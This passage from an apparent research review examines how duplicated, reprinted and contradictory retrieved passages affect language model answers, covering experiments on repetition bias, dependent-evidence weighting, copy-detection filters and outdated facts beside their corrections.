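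The size of the paraphrase effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, with 200 questions, two independent samples could differ by about 9 points by chance, and only the Gemini gap is clearly larger than that. Using the same questions in both conditions would make the comparison more precise, and the effect does have the same direction in all four models. Second, GroupQA has fewer than five documents on each side of an average question, so distinct evidence may often have run out before the limit of ten, while GPT-4o can always write another paraphrase. Part of the gap could therefore come from a difference in the number of passages.

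The questions are contested, so a flip is also not an error. The result concerns what changes a model's answers. When Naphade showed the models all the documents for a question, including both sides, only 10% to 22% of answers changed.

When the prompt began with one document for and one against, models changed their answers less often and needed more additional documents to do so. Repetition also had less effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents now had more influence than paraphrases, although paraphrases were still sometimes stronger in the smaller models. Naphade suggests that systems should deliberately retrieve dissenting views. But counting alone would explain some of this resistance to change, because three documents against one is a weaker majority than three against none.

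The order of the documents had a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 points more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that ChatGPT also tended to favour the evidence that came first, but PaLM2 and Llama2-7B tended to favour the evidence that came later.

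### Separating repetition from a majority

Xie and colleagues also reported that models "follow the herd". On one dataset, ChatGPT kept the answer it had given from memory 30% of the time when one of three passages supported it, and 86% of the time when two did. Following the majority is reasonable if the passages are independent. But each extra passage in this experiment increased both the number of sources and the amount of text supporting an answer, and either could have influenced the model.

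In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two. They gave 13 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of short tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables in each pair differed in only one value, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The values were equally plausible, and the models could not know anything about the invented entities, so only the presentation could favour one value.

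The researchers first measured the model's probability of choosing the value in table A when neither table named a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the probability again. The source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If the probability that the model gives table A's value rises from 50% to 60% when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the initial 50% removes any bias toward a particular value. The team presented each of its 7,440 pairs in both orders to cancel any bias toward a position in the prompt.

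Without repetition, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how much each one changed this preference.

| On the social media side | Copies of the table | Sources | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |
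| Two users, each with the same table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |

In the first arrangement, one user's table appears twice. This doesn't create a majority, yet all 13 models came to prefer that user's value to the government's. The third arrangement has a real majority and no repeated text, and the models kept preferring the government's value. A second copy of the text therefore had an effect of roughly 28 to 30 points, and a second source only 4 to 6. A careful reader would give some weight to the second source and none to the second copy.

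The bias towards repeated text was stronger when neither side named a source, so naming sources offers some protection against it. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the preference for government sources over social media was only 3.4 points before repetition, and repetition shifted it by 33.2 points.

This is the clearest evidence that repetition alone can determine which of several conflicting passages a model's answer follows. However, the setting was artificial. The models could not decline to answer or reason step by step, and because the two values were equally plausible, they had little other basis for choosing between them. The effect may be smaller when one value is implausible or the model already knows the answer.

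### How often news repeats itself, and what reprints do

Repeated text is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Their program compared runs of five words near the start of each article and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They consider this a lower bound because the sample covers only about 28% of the full collection, so many near-copies are missing from it.

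They then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by cause. News agency stories accounted for 52, content shared between papers with the same owner for 40, and syndicated material for 22. Another 27 were false matches caused by boilerplate such as login pages, but deleting boilerplate lines before the comparison left the overall share at 18.9%.

To see how models treat reprints, the same researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as the claim that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Each report was a single sentence under the name of an invented outlet. Four models judged each claim True or False. The table shows the percentage of false claims they accepted.

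| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| 3 copies, different outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| 5 copies, different outlets | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| 10 copies, different outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| 3 copies, same outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| 3 different wordings, different outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

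With two more copies of the same report, Llama 3.2 and phi4 went from rejecting most of the claims to accepting most of them. For Llama, 52 of the 80 verdicts changed to True and none changed the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after a single report, so repetition had little room to increase acceptance. Acceptance rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by too little to rule out chance.

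The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. They had no way to tell them apart, so the experiment measures how much published support a judge needs before it accepts an unfamiliar claim. For Llama and phi4, three printings of the same report were often enough.

Llama and phi4 accepted steadily fewer claims as the number of copies rose from three to ten, though still far more than with one report. A longer prompt does not explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when the team placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. Llama's acceptance fell to 40% in that test, so the additional text may explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit without a verdict and counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance from 50% to 61%. The cause of the remaining drop is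 unknown.

The models also differed in which kind of repetition affected their answers. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried the same outlet's name, so it responded to the number of outlets. Phi4 responded to both the number of copies and the number of outlets. Different wordings had the largest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so paraphrased copies would affect it more than exact ones.

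Repeats from one outlet did not sway Llama, which seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that one user's repeated table did sway the same 3-billion-parameter model. The difference in tasks could explain this. A small influence is enough to settle a model's choice between two equally plausible values, but it may not be enough to make the model accept a single claim that it has to judge true or false.

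### Is it an illusory truth effect?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the illusory truth effect, in which people rate statements as truer after hearing them more than once. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Naphade applies the term to the GroupQA result, and Schuster and colleagues describe repetition bias as a counterpart to the human effect.

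Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for the effect directly. They had four models play social media users scrolling through five short feeds, with one statement appearing in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones for truth, importance, interest and sentiment on a scale from 1 to 7. The study included the last three ratings because a repeated statement might get higher ratings for everything. Psychologists call this general liking for familiar things the mere exposure effect.

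| Change in rating for the repeated statement | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, since its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, which fits a general familiarity effect better. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. An earlier test, published in 2023, found that only truth ratings rose in an OpenAI model that has since been retired.

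The comparison is between statements the model has seen five times and statements it has never seen, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing a statement once. The experiment with news reprints can, because it includes a single report. None of these studies tests whether ease of processing plays any role in a language model, so "illusory truth" fairly describes the behaviour of some models but doesn't explain it.

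### Repetition often makes a model more certain

Song and colleagues proposed that several relevant passages can spread a generator's probability over competing answers. Passages that repeat one answer often concentrate the probability on that answer instead.

Metales and colleagues reran part of their test with "Unsure" as a third option. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose it when given a single unverified report, but much less often when given three copies of the same sentence. For the false claims, phi4 went from 68% Unsure and 33% True to 4% Unsure and 96% True. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 89% Unsure to 41%, and it answered True for every claim it was no longer unsure about.

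In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) took trivia questions that four models had answered correctly and placed a false statement before each one, for example that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They repeated the statement up to ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell from 92% with one statement to 69% with ten, and Llama-2-13B's fell from 36% to 16%. With more repetitions, the entropy of the wrong answers decreased in all four models, while the entropy of the correct answers levelled off.

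These averages cover different sets of questions, because more answers become wrong as the repetitions increase. They still show that a system's wrong answers are, on average, more confident after heavy repetition than after one false statement.

Repeating evidence can raise entropy before lowering it. Suppose a generator initially gives the library's new closing time, "5 p.m.", a probability of 0.9, but the prompt repeats the outdated page, which says "6 p.m." As probability shifts to "6 p.m.", entropy rises until the two answers are equally likely, then returns to its starting value when "6 p.m." reaches 0.9. A system that flags high entropy would flag answers near the midpoint but miss the final error. If the two answers start out equally likely, repetition lowers entropy from the beginning. Redundancy can therefore make answers both more stable and less accurate.

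### Telling a model about the copies

Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to assess each source's credibility, which included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of preference between sources.

One version of the news experiment added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. With three copies, phi4 still accepted 82% of the false claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 74%, neither a significant change. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate fell to 79% with three copies and to 20% with ten.

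Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. It had accepted 64% of the same claims from a single report without a note, and its acceptance should have stayed near that level if it had merely discounted the copies. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. A note falsely stating that the reports were independent did not significantly raise its acceptance, but a note stating that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered it from 100% to 36%. A wrong provenance label could therefore make this model reject accurate news.

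Schuster and colleagues also tried changing the model itself. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model answers the same prompts without the repeat. The training minimises

L = 0.2 D(t(U) ‖ s(U)) + 0.8 D(t(U) ‖ s(R))

In this formula, t is the original model, s is the copy being trained, U is a prompt without repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution of answers departs from the first. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

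The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 in conflicts between a government agency and an unattributed table. It also reduced the preference for the agency, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method worked on types of source absent from the training data, but the team tested it only on the same kind of table, so it may not work on ordinary documents.

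### Showing one report per copy chain

Another option is to remove the copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues tested this on a simulated stream of news, in which a judge model decides which claims another model should learn. Their detector groups reports it identifies as copies into chains, and the judge is given only the earliest report in each chain. In the main test, each false claim came from one report with ten verbatim copies.

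| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The filter reduced accepted falsehoods by 10 to 24 points and accepted truths by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, as expected, because that model already accepts a claim based on a single report.

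One reason the gains were not larger is that if the detector misses even one copy in a chain, the judge is given two apparent sources. The simulated detector recognised each verbatim copy with a probability of 0.92. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

This detector failed to link any of 200 articles to versions that phi4 had reworded. The team therefore added a test based on names, numbers, dates and quotations, which a rewrite usually keeps. If fewer than 40% of these items in a later report are new, the system treats that report as a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of reports that two of the researchers had judged independent.

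With both detectors running on real articles into which the team had inserted the claims, the results were better than in the simulation.

| How the false claim spreads | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim or lightly edited copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
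| Two sources that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The figures for copies make the detector look better than it is, because the team found those chains with the same detector it was testing. The figures for rewrites do not have this problem.

Filtering out copied reports reduced acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, from 34% to 24%. Llama's answers depended heavily on the number of reports, so removing copies also removed support for true claims. The filter was still worthwhile when false claims spread by copying, because the share of Llama's accepted claims that were false fell from 36% to 9%. When false claims came from coordinated sources instead, the filter removed support only for true claims, and that share rose from 23% to 30%.

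The filter handles ordinary journalism worse than deliberate rewriting. A reporter who reworks a press release or an agency story usually adds new names and figures, and the test recognised only 17% of such pairs as having the same source. The pairs it missed still reach the judge as separate confirmations. Merging them would also be a mistake, because keeping only one report per chain would discard whatever the reworked version adds.

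## How much should a repeated passage count?

A report that reworks an agency story and adds some new facts should count for something, but less than an independent report. A filter that keeps only one report per copy chain gives the others no weight, while a reader who treats every report as independent gives each one full weight. To judge whether a model overcounts a partly copied report, researchers need its correct weight, which they can calculate exactly in simple cases.

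### The effective number of independent reports

Suppose several volunteers each report how many people entered the Hartwell library last Saturday. Their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance v, and the errors of any two volunteers have a correlation of ρ. The average of k reports then has a variance of

v [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent reports has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k reports are worth:

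n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Reports (k) | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.90 | 1 |

If five volunteers each count the people at a door, their errors are independent and their reports amount to five pieces of evidence, but if four of them copy the fifth's note, all five reports contain the same error and amount to one.

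In the middle column, the volunteers all read the same electronic counter from across the room. Every report includes the counter's error plus the volunteer's own misreading. Here ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the counter. If ρ is 0.5, five readings are worth 1.67 independent reports.

A copied note adds nothing because it repeats both the counter's error and the first volunteer's misreading. A second reading has its own misreading, so averaging the two readings cancels part of the misreading error. More readings can't correct the counter's error, so together they never count for more than 1/ρ reports, which is two in this example.

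Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested what happens when a system ignores the correlation. A small language model read short memos about an invented company and calculated its total revenue from three figures. Each memo differed from the true revenue by a random amount, so every reading of that memo shared the same error. The model also made arithmetic mistakes. Bara then combined the readings into an estimate with an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

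When the calculation treated the readings as independent, the interval contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one reading and 26.3% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. The extra readings barely improved the estimate but kept narrowing the interval. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, the interval from the same calculation contained the true value 92.7% of the time.

Correcting for the shared memo kept the figure between 85.0% and 94.0%. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes, which had a correlation of about 0.72 between readings. By Bara's estimates, 32 readings are worth only 1.2 independent reports once the formula includes this correlation, compared with 2.8 if the mistakes were independent. If the same holds for ordinary text, several summaries of one document by the same model are nearly copies, even if their wording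 differs.

### The correct weight for yes-or-no reports

Most questions put to a RAG system do not ask for a number with a normally distributed error. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, published in November 2026, works out the correct weights for yes-or-no reports and compares language models with them. Each test case has four steps:

1. A hidden state is either 1 or 0. The probability that it is 1, before any reports, is 25%, 50% or 75%.
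2. Two sources each take a reading of the state. The readings are independent, and each is right with probability a.
3. Each source issues three reports. A report normally repeats the source's reading, but with probability e it gives the opposite value.
4. The model receives all six reports, with their sources and the probabilities above, and estimates the probability that the state is 1.

Any single report is right 65% of the time. The dependence δ varies, and is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, the source's reading is always right and each report goes wrong independently. At δ = 1, the reading is right 65% of the time and the reports always match it, so the second and third reports are redundant.

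One independent report multiplies the odds in favour of its value by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The table shows how many independent reports a source's three agreeing reports should count as. The last column gives the resulting probability that the reported value is correct, starting from 50% and with no reports from other sources.

| Dependence δ | Added by second report | Added by third report | Weight of the agreeing source | Resulting probability |
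|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 65% |

At the two middle levels, the formula for normal errors would give 1.875 and 1.364, which are somewhat too high. The correct discount therefore depends on both the kind of error and the correlation.

If a source's reports split two to one, the opposing reports cancel and the source counts as exactly one report at any dependence below 1. In one of the study's prompts, with δ = 0.3 and a starting probability of 50%, the first source reports "1" three times and the second reports 1, 0, 1, in that order. The correct weight is 1.702 + 1 = 2.702, which gives a probability of 84%. Treating all six reports as independent gives 92%. Counting only the earliest report from each source gives 78%, but it would give 50% if the second source's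 "0" had arrived first.

### Asking a model to count each source once

The researchers tested 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. Each model answered every case with and without an added instruction, for each source, to "use only its earliest original report and count it once." The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. In the table, a positive change means the instruction brought the model closer to the correct probability.

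| Model | Answers matching the rule at δ = 0 (of 744) | Change at δ = 0 | Change at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.0440 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.0295 | +0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.0140 | about +0.003 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol gave the correct probability almost every time. When given it, they discarded evidence as told in every case, which made their answers less accurate whenever the dependence δ was below 1. At δ = 0, their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points (the square root of 0.044).

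Without the instruction, Luna erred in the opposite direction. It gave the reports too little weight, so its answers stayed too close to the starting probability. The instruction moved them in the right direction on average, but the improvement was clear only at δ = 0. Even with the instruction, Luna rarely applied the rule. Of its 165 answers that matched the rule's result, 164 were in cases where that result happened to equal the starting probability.

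Haiku gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level of dependence (δ). At δ = 1, where three agreeing reports should count as one, it counted them as 2.9. The instruction therefore helped when dependence was high (0.6 or 1) and hurt when it was low (0 or 0.3). Haiku matched the rule about equally often at both extremes, so its compliance does not explain why the instruction helped at one and hurt at the other.

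Ranking these models only by how well they obey a count-once instruction would nearly reverse their order by how much the instruction helps them at δ = 0. The comparison of individual models was not a planned formal test, but the losses for Opus and Sol follow directly from the rule, because any model that already gives the correct probability will lose accuracy if it faithfully applies a rule that discards evidence.

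The models also ran under different settings. Opus and Sol could reason before answering. The team turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, but both models could still write out their working. When the team told Haiku not to show its working in a later run, its correct probabilities fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how much calculation the settings allowed.

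A gentler note told the model that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The largest loss for any of the four models was only 0.0002, but at δ = 1 the note improved Haiku's score by just 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the count-once instruction.

Another test replaced one report with a verbatim copy, a paraphrase or a new report from the same source. Opus and Sol shifted their probabilities by the correct amount for the new report, and paraphrases had practically the same effect as copies. But each line had an identifier showing which earlier report it came from, so the models did not have to detect the copying.

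### Recognising a shared source without using it

A model may identify two reports as having the same origin and still count them as two pieces of evidence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured the two abilities separately in 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. In one call, the model had to identify which original record each message came from and how complete the record was. In another, it had to choose which of two conflicting claims had better support.

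Because the choices had no correct answer, Zhang and colleagues measured how many percentage points the share of choices shifted when they changed one thing about the reports. They first repeated a report, then had a second person relay the same record, and finally gave the second person a separate record.

| Model | Identified the records | Shift from repeating a report | Shift from a second speaker | Shift from a separate record |
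|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

A careful reader would respond little to the first two changes and more to the third. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B come closest to this pattern. Opus 4.7 identified the records nearly as well, but a simple repetition shifted its choices by 17.3 points. Repetition shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23 points, in the opposite direction from the effect of a separate record.

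A second experiment also varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence. There, replacing a shared record with separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.4. GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on past accuracy, which shifted its choices by 94.3 points, so other factors could have little effect. Shared origin did shift its choices by 42.3 points in the simpler test, so a small effect in one setting does not establish that a model always ignores shared origin.

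Zhang and colleagues then added a rule to the prompts of three Qwen models. The rule covered several kinds of evidence and included a warning against treating repeated reports from the same evidence as independent. It increased the effect of a separate record by 19 to 22 points compared with a table of the same facts without the rule.

The rule looks less favourable when compared with adding irrelevant text of similar length. For Qwen3.6-27B, the separate record had an effect of 44.8 points with the rule and 42.6 points with the irrelevant text. The rule also failed to remove the credit for a second speaker relaying the same record. For Qwen3.5-27B, that effect rose from 6.6 points with the original prompt to 13.6 with the rule.

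Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap with real medical papers. One clinical trial often produces several papers that report different analyses of the same patients. For example, the STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab produced a main report and a later analysis, while ARISE was a separate trial of the same drug.

GPT-5.5 picked out the separate trial in all ten attempts for each of three such groups of papers. But when it assessed the evidence in separate calls, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts per group. It correctly treated exact repeats as adding nothing.

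The team then showed trial identifiers and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In two further groups of papers, this reduced the error from four of five attempts to none, and GPT-5.5 still counted the separate trials. The same change did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B, which made the error every time. The evidence for GPT-5.5 comes from only a handful of medical topics, because repeated attempts at the same question are not independent tests. The error concerns the number of studies, and a second paper on the same trial can still legitimately raise confidence in a claim by adding details.

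### What this means for removing duplicates

Removing an exact copy discards no evidence, but keeping a single passage per source can. The cost depends on how dependent the passages are and on which one the system keeps. For the six-report cases, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculates the average squared error of three simple rules without running a model:

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
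|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Keep the earliest report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count the majority from each source once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

When dependence is low, keeping only a source's earliest report does more harm than ignoring dependence. Taking the majority of the source's reports is better than keeping the earliest at every dependence level below 1, because the other reports may contradict the earliest one. A filter that keeps only the first or highest-ranked passage from each source has the same risk.

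These reports contain a single yes or no, whereas real passages from one source often contain different facts. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured the influence of such passages by giving four models text in favour of one of two answers and recording the probability of that answer relative to the other. Expanding a single record from 40 to 160 words of the same source raised the probability by 3 to 30 points, depending on the model and dataset. A filter that kept only the first 40 words would lose the added influence.

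The same study shows that errors in grouping passages can be harmful in either direction. Splitting 160 words from one source into four records, without changing the words or their order, raised the probability by 10 to 33 points. Merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. These figures measure influence, not accuracy, but they suggest that how a system divides a document into chunks can change how much the document counts.

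Medical reviewers have a more careful method than deletion, which is to link all reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. Krishna and colleagues note that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers to do this. In a RAG system, that would mean grouping passages by origin, removing repeated content within each group and treating the group as one source.

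How much a repeated passage should count depends on where each repetition came from, which the text alone may not reveal. Bara proves this with a simple example. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that they are right is 70%, but if it is independent, the probability is 84.5%. The reports look the same in both cases, so no method that reads only the reports can give the correct probability in both. A duplicate penalty based on similarity of meaning may therefore discard real corroboration.

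Most of these experiments supplied information that rarely accompanies retrieved passages in a working system. The prompts in the yes-or-no study stated the exact dependence, and Metales and colleagues included provenance notes in their reprint experiment. Separate origins do not guarantee independence either, since two datasets can sample the same population and two documents can rely on a third that neither cites. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the concern to AI agents that share a model or a retrieval collection. The agents' messages may contain much less independent information than one would expect from their number.

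Developers can still test a count-once instruction or a filter without knowing how dependent the passages are. They can run the system with and without it on questions whose answers they know, and compare the Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). For the instruction, the difference in Brier scores estimates the same gain or loss that the yes-or-no study measured against exact probabilities. The result applies only to the model, prompt and mix of passages tested.

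## What happens when retrieved passages contradict each other?

Unlike a duplicate, a contradicting passage forces the generator to choose one answer, report both or decline to answer. The best response depends on whether anything in the prompt indicates which passage is right. A newer date often does, but when two claims are undated and come from equally credible sources, the generator has no basis for picking one.

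Such conflicts are common in some collections. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* pairs 1,814 real questions with about 9.6 web paragraphs each, and for 57.2% of the questions, some of the paragraphs explicitly contradict each other. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2026) cites an estimate that even in Wikipedia, about 3.3% of the facts contradict something else in the encyclopedia.

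### An old fact beside its correction

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) varied the token budget and the conflict separately. They studied the memory of AI agents, which store facts from earlier sessions and search them later, but the reading task is the same as in RAG. The stored history is a numbered list of 455 short statements. When two statements conflict, the one with the higher number replaces the other. For example, an early statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it. The correct answer in the test is therefore Kyd, although Beaumarchais really wrote the play.

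The history contains an old value and a new one for 74 of the 100 test questions, and a single value for the other 26. The team ranked the statements by keyword match, filled the budget from the top of the ranking and put the selected statements back in numerical order. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

| Token budget | Mean number of statements | All questions | Old and new value | Single value |
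|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.2 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 8.6 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 | 17.0 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 | 33.6 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The prompt always included the newest statement, so a failed search can't explain the decline. It also included the old statement at every budget, so the larger budgets didn't introduce the conflict.

Most of the errors came from questions with two conflicting values. But the larger budget lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, 13.5 points with a conflict and 11.5 without, although the 11.5-point drop represents only three answers. The groups differed more with a longer history of 2,310 statements. Raising the budget from 64 to 512 tokens then lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 34.9% on questions with a conflict, but raised it from 91.9% to 97.3% on the others. Extra text seems to do the most harm when the model has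 to choose between two values.

Prompt length alone doesn't explain the pattern. With all 455 statements in the prompt, about 7,000 tokens, the model answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 32% at 512 tokens. The difference could be due to chance, or it could arise because the 512-token prompt contains mostly statements that resemble the question, which the earlier experiments found more harmful than unrelated text.

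To isolate the effect of the old statement, Poikarayil and colleagues gave the model two versions of a four-statement prompt for each of the 74 questions. The first version contained the new statement and three unrelated ones. The second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old one. The two versions differed in average length by less than one token. The researchers instructed the model to use only these statements and to treat higher-numbered ones as replacements. A short program could apply this replacement rule before the model reads anything.

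Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated statements, but only 33 (44.6%) with the old statement. The larger and newer Qwen3-14B fell from 74 correct answers to 65 (87.8%). On one question, both models answered "Thomas Kyd" in the first version and "Pierre Beaumarchais" in the second. Across the two models, all 50 answers that changed from right to wrong gave the old value.

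The exact percentages may not carry over to other data, because the team developed the prompt on the same questions and all the questions share one history. But chance is an unlikely explanation, since no answer changed in the other direction in either model. Both versions had the same length and number of statements, so the old statement itself caused the loss.

### How much of this is the model's prior?

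The old values in this test often match world knowledge, and the new ones contradict it. For example, the new values make Harare the capital of France, Swedish the official language of Japan and Kylie Minogue the actor who played Hermione Granger. When a model answers "Paris", it may be failing to apply the rule about newer statements, or it may be relying on what it learned in training.

With no statements in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered 19 of the 26 single-value questions correctly but gave the new value for none of the 74 questions with corrections, so its prior favored other answers. When the prompt included the correction without the old statement, the model gave the new value for all 74. The prior therefore overrode no corrections by itself, but the prior and an old statement together overrode 41.

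One answer shows the influence of the model's prior knowledge. In the version without the old statement, the model gave the capital of France as Harare but added that a false statement had replaced it, and then wrote "Paris", although the prompt never mentioned Paris.

An older result also suggests that prior knowledge interferes with reading. In *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo had to find one sentence in a long document. It scored 93.7% when the sentence concerned a place called Thornfield Hollow and 68.2% when it was a claim about San Francisco that probably differed from the model's training data. The sentences differed in other ways too, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

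Poikarayil and colleagues suggest two tests to separate the explanations. The first reverses the order, so that the familiar value is the newer one. If models then choose correctly almost every time, most of the original errors came from the prior. The second uses unfamiliar entities. Until someone runs such a test, the experiment shows that an old, familiar fact can override its correction, but not that an old fact would do so if both values were equally unfamiliar.

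### When nothing in the prompt settles the conflict

A model can't answer from remembered facts when the question is about something invented. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) put three incompatible statements into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one version, each statement gives a different capital (Fyrundell, Zequarith or Dralveth) for Xaltruvia, an invented country. The prompt gives no reason to believe one statement over the others, so a good answer would point out the disagreement.

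The researchers sorted the answers of ten models into those that named one candidate, those that named several as plausible, and those that declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The table shows five of the models and the average.

| Model | One candidate | Several candidates | Declined or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
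| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Average of ten models | 82.6% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did better in a pilot with 50 documents. They consistently detected the contradiction and typically did not give a single definitive answer.

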